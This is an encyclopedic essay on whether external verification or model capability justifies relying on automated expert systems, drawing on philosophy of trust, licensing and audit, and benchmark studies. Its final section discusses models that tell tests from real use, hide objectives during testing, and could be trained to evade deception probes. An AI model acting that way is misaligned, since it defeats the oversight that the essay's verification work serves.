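# External verification as the basis of trust in automated expert systems

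## What it means to rely on an expert one cannot check

An automated expert system is software that makes judgements or decisions normally reserved for trained experts, such as which antibiotic to give, whether a contract clause is enforceable, or how much tax a household owes. Some of these systems apply rules that specialists wrote, and others use a model that learned from data. Most users act on the output without checking it because they lack the training to do so. People rely on surgeons and structural engineers in the same way, partly because other people have examined, reviewed, audited and supervised them. For software, the equivalent is external verification, in which parties other than the developer check the system using methods that others can inspect. A competing reason to rely on a system is the capability of its model, meaning what the model can achieve on a task, which developers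 usually report as an average score.

### From hand-written rules to language models

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s combined a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules about a narrow subject with an inference engine that applied those rules to a case. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote at Stanford University in the early 1970s, is the standard example. It identified bacteria that cause severe infections such as meningitis, recommended antibiotics and adjusted the dose to the patient's weight. One of its rules was roughly this: if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no known source elsewhere in the body), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

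MYCIN worked backwards from its goal of identifying which organism to treat. It looked up the rules whose conclusions named an organism, then tried to establish each rule's conditions by applying further rules or, where it had none, prompting the physician for information. Specialists used their judgement to assign each rule a certainty factor, such as 0.7, for the strength of the evidence. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so that 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. A physician who doubted a conclusion could ask for the reasoning, and the program displayed the rules it had used. Specialists later graded its advice in a blinded evaluation, although hospitals never used it routinely.

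Many current systems instead run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. MYCIN could not advise on a broken wrist, but a language model will answer questions about wrists, withholding tax and subjects on which nobody has ever tested it. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical parameters, which no one can read and dispute as a physician could dispute one of MYCIN's rules. It can explain an answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Developers also replace or retrain their models often, sometimes under the same product name, so a test result from March may concern a different system from the one in use in September.

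### The layperson's problem

The problem of relying on judgement one cannot assess is much older than software. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) asked how a layperson, B, can rationally believe a claim, p, on the word of an expert, A. B has not done the inquiry that would supply evidence for p, is not competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence, and may not even understand it. Hardwig answers that B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons bear on whether A knows the subject, but they add nothing to the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with someone who holds the evidence.

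Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson defers to expert opinion where it exists, and that insisting on thinking for oneself leads to cruder and less reliable beliefs. He expected many philosophers to reject this. The layperson may refuse to defer on finding that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. The layperson may also ask a second expert about the first, but this only extends the reliance, which now includes the second expert's judgement of the first as well as the first expert's judgement of the original claim. Experts also rely on other experts for much of their own work. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

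With an automated system, it is harder to find someone who has evidence for a given answer. A tax adviser who says an expense is deductible should have looked it up. When a language model gives the same answer, its developers can describe how they trained it, but they have not researched the expense and mostly could not. If anyone has evidence about that answer, it is probably someone who has checked it or enough answers like it.

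### Five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought Hardwig had been too quick to describe the layperson's trust as blind. He imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree, and he listed five kinds of evidence that the novice might use to choose between them:

- the arguments that each presents
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials
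- evidence of interests and biases
- past track records

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot assess most of what the expert says in support of a view. When two experts disagree, the novice can notice that one rebuts every objection and the other never does, and Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of superior expertise. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth delivery, because coached witnesses have it too. Language models nearly always argue smoothly, so their fluency is very weak evidence of expertise.

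Agreement looks more promising, since a user can put one question to several models within a minute. Goldman used a short piece of probability theory to show when it helps. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on this ratio:

[P(X believes H, given H) × P(Y believes H, given H and X's belief)] ÷ [P(X believes H, given not-H) × P(Y believes H, given not-H and X's belief)]

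A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert is just as likely to agree with the first when a claim is false as when it is true. Suppose each expert affirms true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. One expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which takes a novice from 50% confidence to 80%. A second, independent expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, to about 94%. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes leaves the novice at 80%, and so do a hundred disciples. Repeated runs of one model are close to the disciples' case. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and where that text is wrong or out of date, they may well make the same mistakes.

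A program has no financial interest in the advice it gives, but its developer does, because it has a product to sell. Goldman cites an analysis by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a reason to treat a developer's own accuracy figures with some caution until someone else has reproduced them, although it concerns drugs rather than software and does not prove that the companies' studies were wrong. The companies may have studied better drugs.

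Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence about an expert. He argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present answer may still be able to judge past ones, because laypeople can sometimes check a statement later. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore confirm that someone was repeatedly right about matters the novice could not judge at the time.

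A track record is easier to build for software than for people, because testers can run a system on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. But many expert answers are never confirmed or refuted as plainly as the prediction of an eclipse. A taxpayer whose return nobody examines does not find out whether the advice was correct. Also, after a system is updated, its track record is evidence about the earlier version.

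Critics of Goldman's approach object that applying his criteria well takes the very expertise that the novice lacks. Someone has to decide which past cases are relevant, for instance, or tell a serious credential from an empty one. The objection seems right for a single user with one question and little time, but it is much weaker for an institution that employs experts and has access to the system. Such institutions also supply third-party appraisal, the only one of Goldman's five sources of evidence that a system cannot produce for itself. Goldman reads a credential as the certifiers' agreement that a candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. He argues that credentials need not rest only on experts' approval of one another, because once a few experts have proved themselves by their track records, novices have grounds to accept their judgments of others.

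### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude towards other people, and trustworthiness as a property that those people may or may not have. Most philosophers also separate trust from mere reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock may be disappointed if it breaks, but not betrayed. By that standard, much talk of trust in software is about reliance. In *Trust in engineering*, Philip Nickel argues that people rely directly on the artefact and trust the engineers who "stand behind" it. On this usage, a system's trustworthiness is whatever justifies relying on it. People's willingness to rely on it is a separate matter and is much easier to measure.

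In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill calls having more trust "a stupid aim". People who gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud, already trusted too much. O'Neill aims instead to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Mistrust can also be misplaced. Her 2009 lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, gives the example of parents who refused the measles vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to the greater risk.

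Popularity is poor evidence that an expert deserves trust. O'Neill reports a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but this measures respondents' attitudes and cannot show whether a given doctor deserves that trust. She makes the same point against the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. A developer who cites the number of people using its medical or legal assistant is making the same kind of claim.

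O'Neill argues that people need evidence of trustworthiness, and that they need indirect ways of getting it when they cannot gather it first-hand. Audits, professional qualifications and inspections can both give professionals a reason to perform well and give less expert people evidence to judge them by. She thinks many existing arrangements fail to do one or both. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, which may protect the hospital from liability but gives the patients no basis for a judgement. In her Reith Lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) describes performance indicators that officials choose because they are easy to measure, which give schools a reason to pick an easier examination board even where the syllabus is worse. She also sees no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, since auditors and examiners may themselves be untrustworthy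 and people must at some point trust without checking.

### Four mechanisms

Four mechanisms do much of the external checking of human experts, and each has a counterpart for software.

| Mechanism | Question it answers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Do other experts find the method, or a particular answer, sound? | Before publication or release, and on samples of answers during use |
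| Admission or licensing test | Does the candidate reach the minimum standard for a defined set of tasks? | Before permission to practise, and again after a major change |
| Audit | Did the system, and the organisation running it, meet stated criteria? | At intervals or after a complaint, looking back over a period |
| Drift monitoring | Is performance still what it was at approval? | Throughout use |

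Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, whether caused by the cases it receives, the world or the system itself. A licence is permission to perform defined tasks under defined conditions. The licensing body can restrict or withdraw it.

Suppose a company sells a system that drafts tax advice for self-employed people, and one client, a piano teacher, wants to know whether she can deduct part of her rent. Before release, the system goes through peer review, in which tax advisers with no stake in the company read the developer's account of how it built and tested the system, along with a few hundred drafts. The reviewers notice that the system uses a shortcut for mixed-use rooms that gives most people the right figure but is wrong for anyone who teaches at home only in term time. The developer corrects it. An examining body then tests the system on cases the developer has never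 seen. The system passes on the domestic income of sole traders and fails on foreign income, so the licence covers only sole traders' domestic income, and a human adviser must sign every draft.

In April the legislature changes the allowance for working at home. January's test result cannot reflect the change, but drift monitoring can detect it. The advisers who sign the drafts had been correcting 3 in every 100, and by June they are correcting 9. The increase could be due to the new law, a different mix of clients, or an update the developer installed in May, and someone has to look at the corrected drafts to find out.

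In the autumn, auditors draw 400 of the company's files at random and compare them with the terms of the licence. Most of the advice is accurate, but for six weeks the company had also been serving clients with foreign income. The reviewers and examiners could not have found this because it began after their checks, and the monthly error count did not separate clients by type.

The piano teacher sees none of this work. At most she sees an entry in a public register, listing the tasks the licence covers, the version the examiners tested and the date of the last audit. By O'Neill's standard, the entry is useful to her only if she can understand it and the body that keeps the register would have changed it after a bad result.

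## Capability of the model as a reason for trust

The piano teacher in the example above might decide that she does not need the register. If the model behind her tax software gives better answers than most tax advisers, she seems to have at least as much reason to rely on it as on one of them, whether or not anyone has inspected it. Her reasoning needs three premises:

- The model matches or beats experts on the tasks she cares about.
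- It does as well on real cases as it did in the comparison with experts.
- Better models make fewer errors, so the remaining risk shrinks with each release.

If all of these are true, external verification adds little, and society would do better to spend its money on improving models than on auditing them.

Developers rarely state the argument this bluntly, but they use parts of it. OpenAI argues in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of a new flagship model, that users can delegate tasks with more confidence because Astra is much better than earlier models at interpreting their intent. The company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, says in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* that people can offload more of their work as capabilities improve. Neither claims that capability makes checking unnecessary, and OpenAI runs automated monitors on Astra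 while customers use it.

### How models compare with professionals

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into test tasks covering 44 occupations. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a professional and a model. They judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. According to BusinessGhana, the figure for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier, was 13.7%. OpenAI has an interest in impressive results, but there is some reassurance in the fact that a rival's model came first in its test.

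In medicine, some systems have outperformed individual doctors on test cases. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., 2026) compared a clinical system called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations in Polish. Both had to gather information during the consultation before reaching a diagnosis. Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82% of cases, against 57% for the physicians, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.7 to 32.7). Doctorina also scored 89.4 on the choice of tests and 83.7 on initial treatment, against 66.9 and 61.2 for the physicians.

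*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that frontier models significantly outperform individual physicians on the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes from hospital case conferences. It attributes this to the models' combination of a generalist's breadth and a specialist's depth, which no one doctor can match across the whole of medicine. But it also questions whether a single doctor is the right comparison. A patient with a baffling illness would normally see several specialists, and outperforming each of them alone is easier than outperforming the group.

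These results make it plausible that models match or beat experts on many self-contained tasks, and the models tested in GDPval now have stronger successors. But a win rate does not measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to grade the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so a little under 2 in every 100 of its deliverables were catastrophic. The study gives no matching figure for the professionals, who presumably also make dangerous mistakes sometimes.

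### From the comparison to real cases

GDPval's tasks come with precise instructions and all the necessary files, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to look in the files, GPT-5 did worse. GDPval also excludes work that involves conversation between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software. The patients in the Doctorina study were synthetic, and a real patient may forget a symptom or mention it only when leaving. Examination scores are an even weaker basis for predicting performance at work, because examinations resemble the job less closely.

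Similar-looking tasks can also give very different results. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks in developing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their answers about 30% higher.

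The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Of those who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had some training in how to prompt it. Averaged over both AI groups, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower, and the share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 15% to about 35%.

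Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had graders who did not know the right answer score each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. The graders gave AI users higher marks, even among people who had got the answer wrong. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would therefore have been less likely to notice the mistakes.

The 19-point figure comes from one task of this kind, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would go wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the instructions. The figure does not estimate AI's effect on consulting in general, and a current model might well solve the task. The more lasting finding is that many of the consultants could not tell that the task was beyond the tool's competence, even though this was their own line of work and their performance in the experiment could affect their bonuses.

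In a smaller study, *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four newer models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. In the reconciliation task, a model had to decide whether a closing balance followed from the opening balance and a log of 15 to 24 transactions, and give the amount of any discrepancy. The models had similar accuracy across all six kinds of work, from 92.7% to 96.9%, but their accuracy on reconciliation ranged from 31.9% to 98.6%. The weakest model was right about as often as a coin toss on whether the accounts balanced, and much less often on the amount.

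Two of the other models scored above 97% on reconciliation, so a buyer could have avoided the problem by choosing a more capable model for that task. But the buyer would first have had to test reconciliation separately, because the problem barely showed in the overall average.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

Even on a single task, an average does not show how a system fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering to measure this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. It divides reliability into four dimensions and uses twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

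| Dimension | What the researchers did | How they scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times under the same conditions | Whether outcomes agreed, whether the agent took similar actions in a similar order, and how much cost and time varied |
| Robustness | Injected tool failures, changed data formats and interfaces, and paraphrased the instructions | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by original accuracy, capped at 1 |
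| Predictability | Prompted the agent for its confidence after each task | Whether confidence matched the success rate, and whether it was higher for successes than for failures |
| Safety | Used a language model to look for breaches of set rules, such as taking an unauthorised action | 1 minus the share of tasks with a breach multiplied by the average severity of the breaches |

The researchers measure outcome consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the result over all tasks. Suppose two agents are each 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so p is either 1 or 0 and its score is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so p is 0.6 and its score is 0.04. A firm could give the first agent the 60 tasks it can do and keep the rest for people,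 but it could not tell in advance which of the second agent's answers would be wrong.

Predictability needs more than one metric for a related reason. An agent that states 90% confidence on every task, and is right on 90% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence does not help anyone choose which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. Choosing requires discrimination, which the researchers measure as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A third metric, the Brier score, combines both properties. The researchers compute it as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

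Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare disasters, for example if an agent behaved safely 99% of the time but caused catastrophic harm the other 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked through two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the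 other 24.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The details are uneven:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and agents often failed on a repeat of a task they had just solved. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.
- Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and models differed widely in how much.
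- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules. Their most common breach was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. The metric may also partly explain the result, since an agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent.

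Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about law or medicine. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and another setup might give different results. The study also does not include GPT-6 Astra. It does establish that gains in accuracy over these two years did not bring equal gains in reliability.

### What better models have fixed

Defenders of the argument from capability can fairly reply that capability is necessary and has already removed many earlier failures. Auditing would not make GPT-4o a good financial analyst. In Ahuja's study, 25 combinations of model, task and setup produced a perfect answer in a single demonstration but did not meet the stricter standard for regulated use, and inaccuracy was at least part of the reason in 22 of them. On OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, which covers false claims by the model about its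 own abilities, Astra's rate is 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On computer tasks that the company chose because they tend to provoke unwanted behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell from 22.0% to 2.4%. Both results come from the developer's own tests, which outsiders cannot inspect, but falls of that size probably reflect some real improvement.

A stronger version of the reply is that enough capability would make separate measures of reliability redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence every time. But they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Short of that point, two equally accurate systems can be very different to work with, as the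 two agents with 60% accuracy show.

A lower error rate does not always reduce the remaining risk, which also depends on how carefully people check. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and staff who distrust it read everything and catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. Its successor makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but the staff have stopped reading, so all 20 get through, twice as many as before. Similarly, the consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand task spent less time on it and were wrong more often than colleagues who did not use it.

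A more capable model can be harder to check. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra solves problems in fewer written steps. The company says it takes this decline seriously.

### What it costs to check the output

Checking takes up much of the time that a capable model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the saving for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. If M is the model's working time, R the time for review, H the time a professional needs for the whole task and w the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, the expected time is:

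M + R + (1 − w)H

Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's output. Without review, GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional. If the professional reviews every output and redoes the task when the output isn't good enough, GPT-5's win rate of 39% gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have made the professional slower. Capability therefore matters, since it turned a loss into a small gain. But even if every output were good enough, reviewing all of them would limit the professional to being about 3.6 times faster. Saving more time requires reviewing less, which is safe only if people know which outputs don't need review.

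Ahuja measured how much of each model's output a person must check to leave no more than 1% of the items wrong. Each model worked in three setups. In the first, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite the source passage and state its confidence for each item, so that a reviewer could start with the least confident ones. The third added a pass in which the model reread and corrected its output. Ahuja set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and applied it to the other half, as a firm would set a threshold in a pilot and then rely on it for new work.

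| Setup | Accuracy | Share a person must inspect | Error limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain setup was slightly more accurate, but it gave a reviewer no basis for skipping anything. Adding citations and confidence levels halved the amount a reviewer had to read. The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and saved only a little more reading. The counts show that three configurations without the self-check also broke the error limit, although Ahuja writes that only the setup with it did. A firm that skipped half the output would therefore have exceeded its own limit in some cases.

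When the models summarised long fund documents, their stated confidence was also hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 0.52 where guessing gives 0.5. Ahuja is an independent researcher working alone with a small sample, and the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

### Two systems over 1,000 cases

Suppose a tax office can choose between two systems. Over 1,000 cases, System A makes 50 errors and flags nothing for review. System B makes 100 errors but flags 150 cases, including 85 of the errors. On accuracy alone, System A is better, at 95% compared with 90%.

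Assume for now that a reviewer who looks at a wrong answer always notices the error. The office then has these options:

| Option | Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, no review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| System A, 150 random reviews | 150 | 7.5 on average | 42.5 on average |
| System A, 700 random reviews | 700 | 35 on average | 15 on average |
| System B, flagged cases only | 150 | 85 | 15 |

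With B, staff accept 850 answers unread, and 15 of those (about 1.8%) are wrong. With A and no review, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. Because nothing indicates where A's errors are, the office would have to review 700 cases to bring the number of unnoticed errors down to 15. At ten minutes a case, that would take about 117 hours, compared with 25 for B.

Whether B is worth those 25 hours depends on how much harm an unnoticed error does. B requires 150 reviews and leaves 35 fewer unnoticed errors than A with no review, so it is worthwhile if preventing one unnoticed error is worth more than about 4.3 reviews. Staff also have to correct the 85 errors they find, which raises the threshold to about 9.1 reviews if each correction takes as long as two reviews. B may not be worth it for drafts of routine emails, but it almost certainly is for antibiotic doses.

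B's advantage also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch in the flagged cases. It shrinks as they miss more, and disappears once they miss more than about 41%. They could easily miss that many if the wrong answers are as persuasive as the ones in the consulting experiment.

Greater capability could reverse the result. A System C that made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases and flagged none would leave fewer unnoticed errors than B, even with no review. The office would still need evidence that C's error rate is that low on the office's own cases. If testers checked 300 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, they could only just rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. B's flags need the same kind of testing, since an update could change which errors B flags while leaving its accuracy at 90%.

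## The argument from how human experts are trusted

Before a tax office hires a human adviser, it looks at her qualifications, her references and any complaints against her. It does not ask how her brain handles a tax return. An argument by analogy suggests that a similar file of evidence could justify relying on software:

1. People are often justified in relying on experts whose reasoning they cannot inspect.
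2. External checks on those experts are what justifies the reliance.
3. Outsiders can apply the same kinds of check to automated systems.
4. Reliance on a system that has passed such checks can therefore be justified in the same way.

The argument does not show that any current system deserves reliance, because everything depends on the checks. All three premises are open to objections.

### Opacity in people and machines

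*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) supports the first premise with the example of a surgeon. A hospital can authorise her to operate without a theory of how her mind works. It needs evidence that she is competent in a defined role, records of how her patients fare, the threat of a malpractice suit and a way to withdraw her authority. Examiners may ask her how a disease or a treatment works, but they judge her performance, not the neural process behind each decision.

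Medicine also relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. He argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of its decisions. Konrad and colleagues note that Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that people may demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. If a bank does not have to explain a loan officer's thinking, its critics need a further reason to demand an equivalent explanation of its software.

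Some differences might provide such a reason. An aspirin tablet contains the same compound that researchers tested, whereas a developer can change a model and keep its name. Colleagues can question a surgeon, though her explanation may be a rationalisation, and they know from their own experience what kinds of mistake people make. A surgeon who performs one operation well can probably learn a similar one, but inferences from one task to the next are much less safe with language models. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which models recognised letters but could not count them reliably, and Ahuja found similarly uneven performance in work on financial documents.

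These differences don't affect the first premise, which is about people. But they mean that a successful check on a model supports relying on it for a narrower range of tasks than a similar check on a person would. Konrad and colleagues therefore want permission to cover a specific deployment (one use of a model by a named organisation) rather than the model in general. The same model could then be allowed for low-stakes drafting and prohibited for autonomous diagnosis.

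### How a check from outside can justify a belief

The second premise needs an account of how outside checks can justify believing a result that nobody has worked through. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer one for computer simulations. They call a process essentially opaque if no human, with limited time and mental capacity, could access and check all its steps. Most scientific computing is opaque in this sense. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, a researcher is still justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce true results.

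The theory adapts Goldman's process reliabilism, including his example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more probable that the next cup will be good, while a good cup from an unreliable machine was just luck. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares the program with the mathematical model it is supposed to implement, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
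- Robustness analysis, which looks at whether differently built models agree. Epidemiologists compared a simulation of individual Italians with one of linked populations, for example.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's original theory does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who rely on a verification procedure must have reasons to think that the procedure itself works. For instance, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is worthless if the program that is supposed to randomise its starting positions fails to do so. Justification therefore rests on a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. O'Neill met the same difficulty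 with auditors, so it is not unique to computers.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types of reliability indicator. The first, technical performance, covers accuracy, error rates and tolerance of changed conditions. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether the system's concepts and methods fit what is known about the subject. The third is social and consists of the debates and replications through which a research community accepts or rejects the results.

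Durán's main example of why accuracy is not enough is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 identity photographs. Its discrimination score was 0.954, close to the maximum of 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently detected a real difference between the two sets of photographs. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts, and no accepted theory connects that with the distance between a person's eyes. Durán concludes that the score does not justify believing that any given person is a criminal.

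He also discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors tend to assume that such a model predicts what would happen if all patients received the same care, and the care of these patients had differed. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the rating might deny them the care that had made it accurate. A test against past outcomes would not reveal the problem, but a lung specialist reviewing the results might well notice it.

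Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators, what to do when they conflict, or how much evidence a certifier needs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that how much is enough depends on who is using the system and how serious an error would be. Their example is a rescue robot for police officers searching a suspected bomb laboratory. When the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The robot's radiation map is designed for solid sources, so an officer who does not know this could misjudge a contaminated room even if the map works as intended.

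Schmidt and Blatt also think that most users cannot assess reliability for themselves and need institutions that certify it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a distinction that helps explain why. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a model reaches its decisions and recognising that the method is sound, while extrinsic trust comes from evidence about how the model performs. A layperson cannot gain intrinsic trust in a system for complex expert work, however simple the system is, because they do not know what sound reasoning in that field looks like. The piano teacher could read every rule in a small tax program and still not know whether they were right.

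Certifiers, however, need to know something about how a system works internally. Schmidt and Blatt would require developers to give them a "construction model", which lists the main components, the design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would not know what kinds of error to look for. On this view, external verification means checking by outsiders, who may need to see more than the system's outputs.

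Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that Durán and Formanek address opacity but not agency. Scientists who depend on a colleague's result are trusting an agent who can answer for it, and an opaque program is not such an agent. Certification only partly solves this problem, because it supplies people who answer for the quality of the check but nobody who has worked out the particular result.

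### Looking inside the model instead

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its internal computations. If they succeeded completely, experts could inspect the model's reasoning and would depend less on track records and tests. Konrad and colleagues accept that such evidence is useful but call it a fallacy to make the decision to use a system depend on it. They argue that the evidence is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or can stop it.

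They also cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, who found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations identified hazards and how well its outputs did. Someone who looked only at the internals would have greatly overestimated the model's behaviour.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the opposing case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that outside testing can establish whether a model has a certain capability, and can set bounds on its bias or its sensitivity to changed conditions. They deny that it can rule out hidden objectives or deception, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), some models can distinguish tests from real use and adapt their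 behaviour.

Suppose a model without a hidden objective always passes a certain test, and a model with one passes with probability q. A pass then multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by q. If q is 0.2, a pass reduces a 10% probability of a hidden objective to about 2%. If a model with a hidden objective would conceal it in every test, q is 1, and the probability stays at 10% even after a thousand passes.

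Interpretability may help here. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 10 out of every 11 flags would be false alarms. The researchers also had access to the model's internals, which independent verifiers usually lack. And a developer could train a model to pass a probe's test without making it behave any better.

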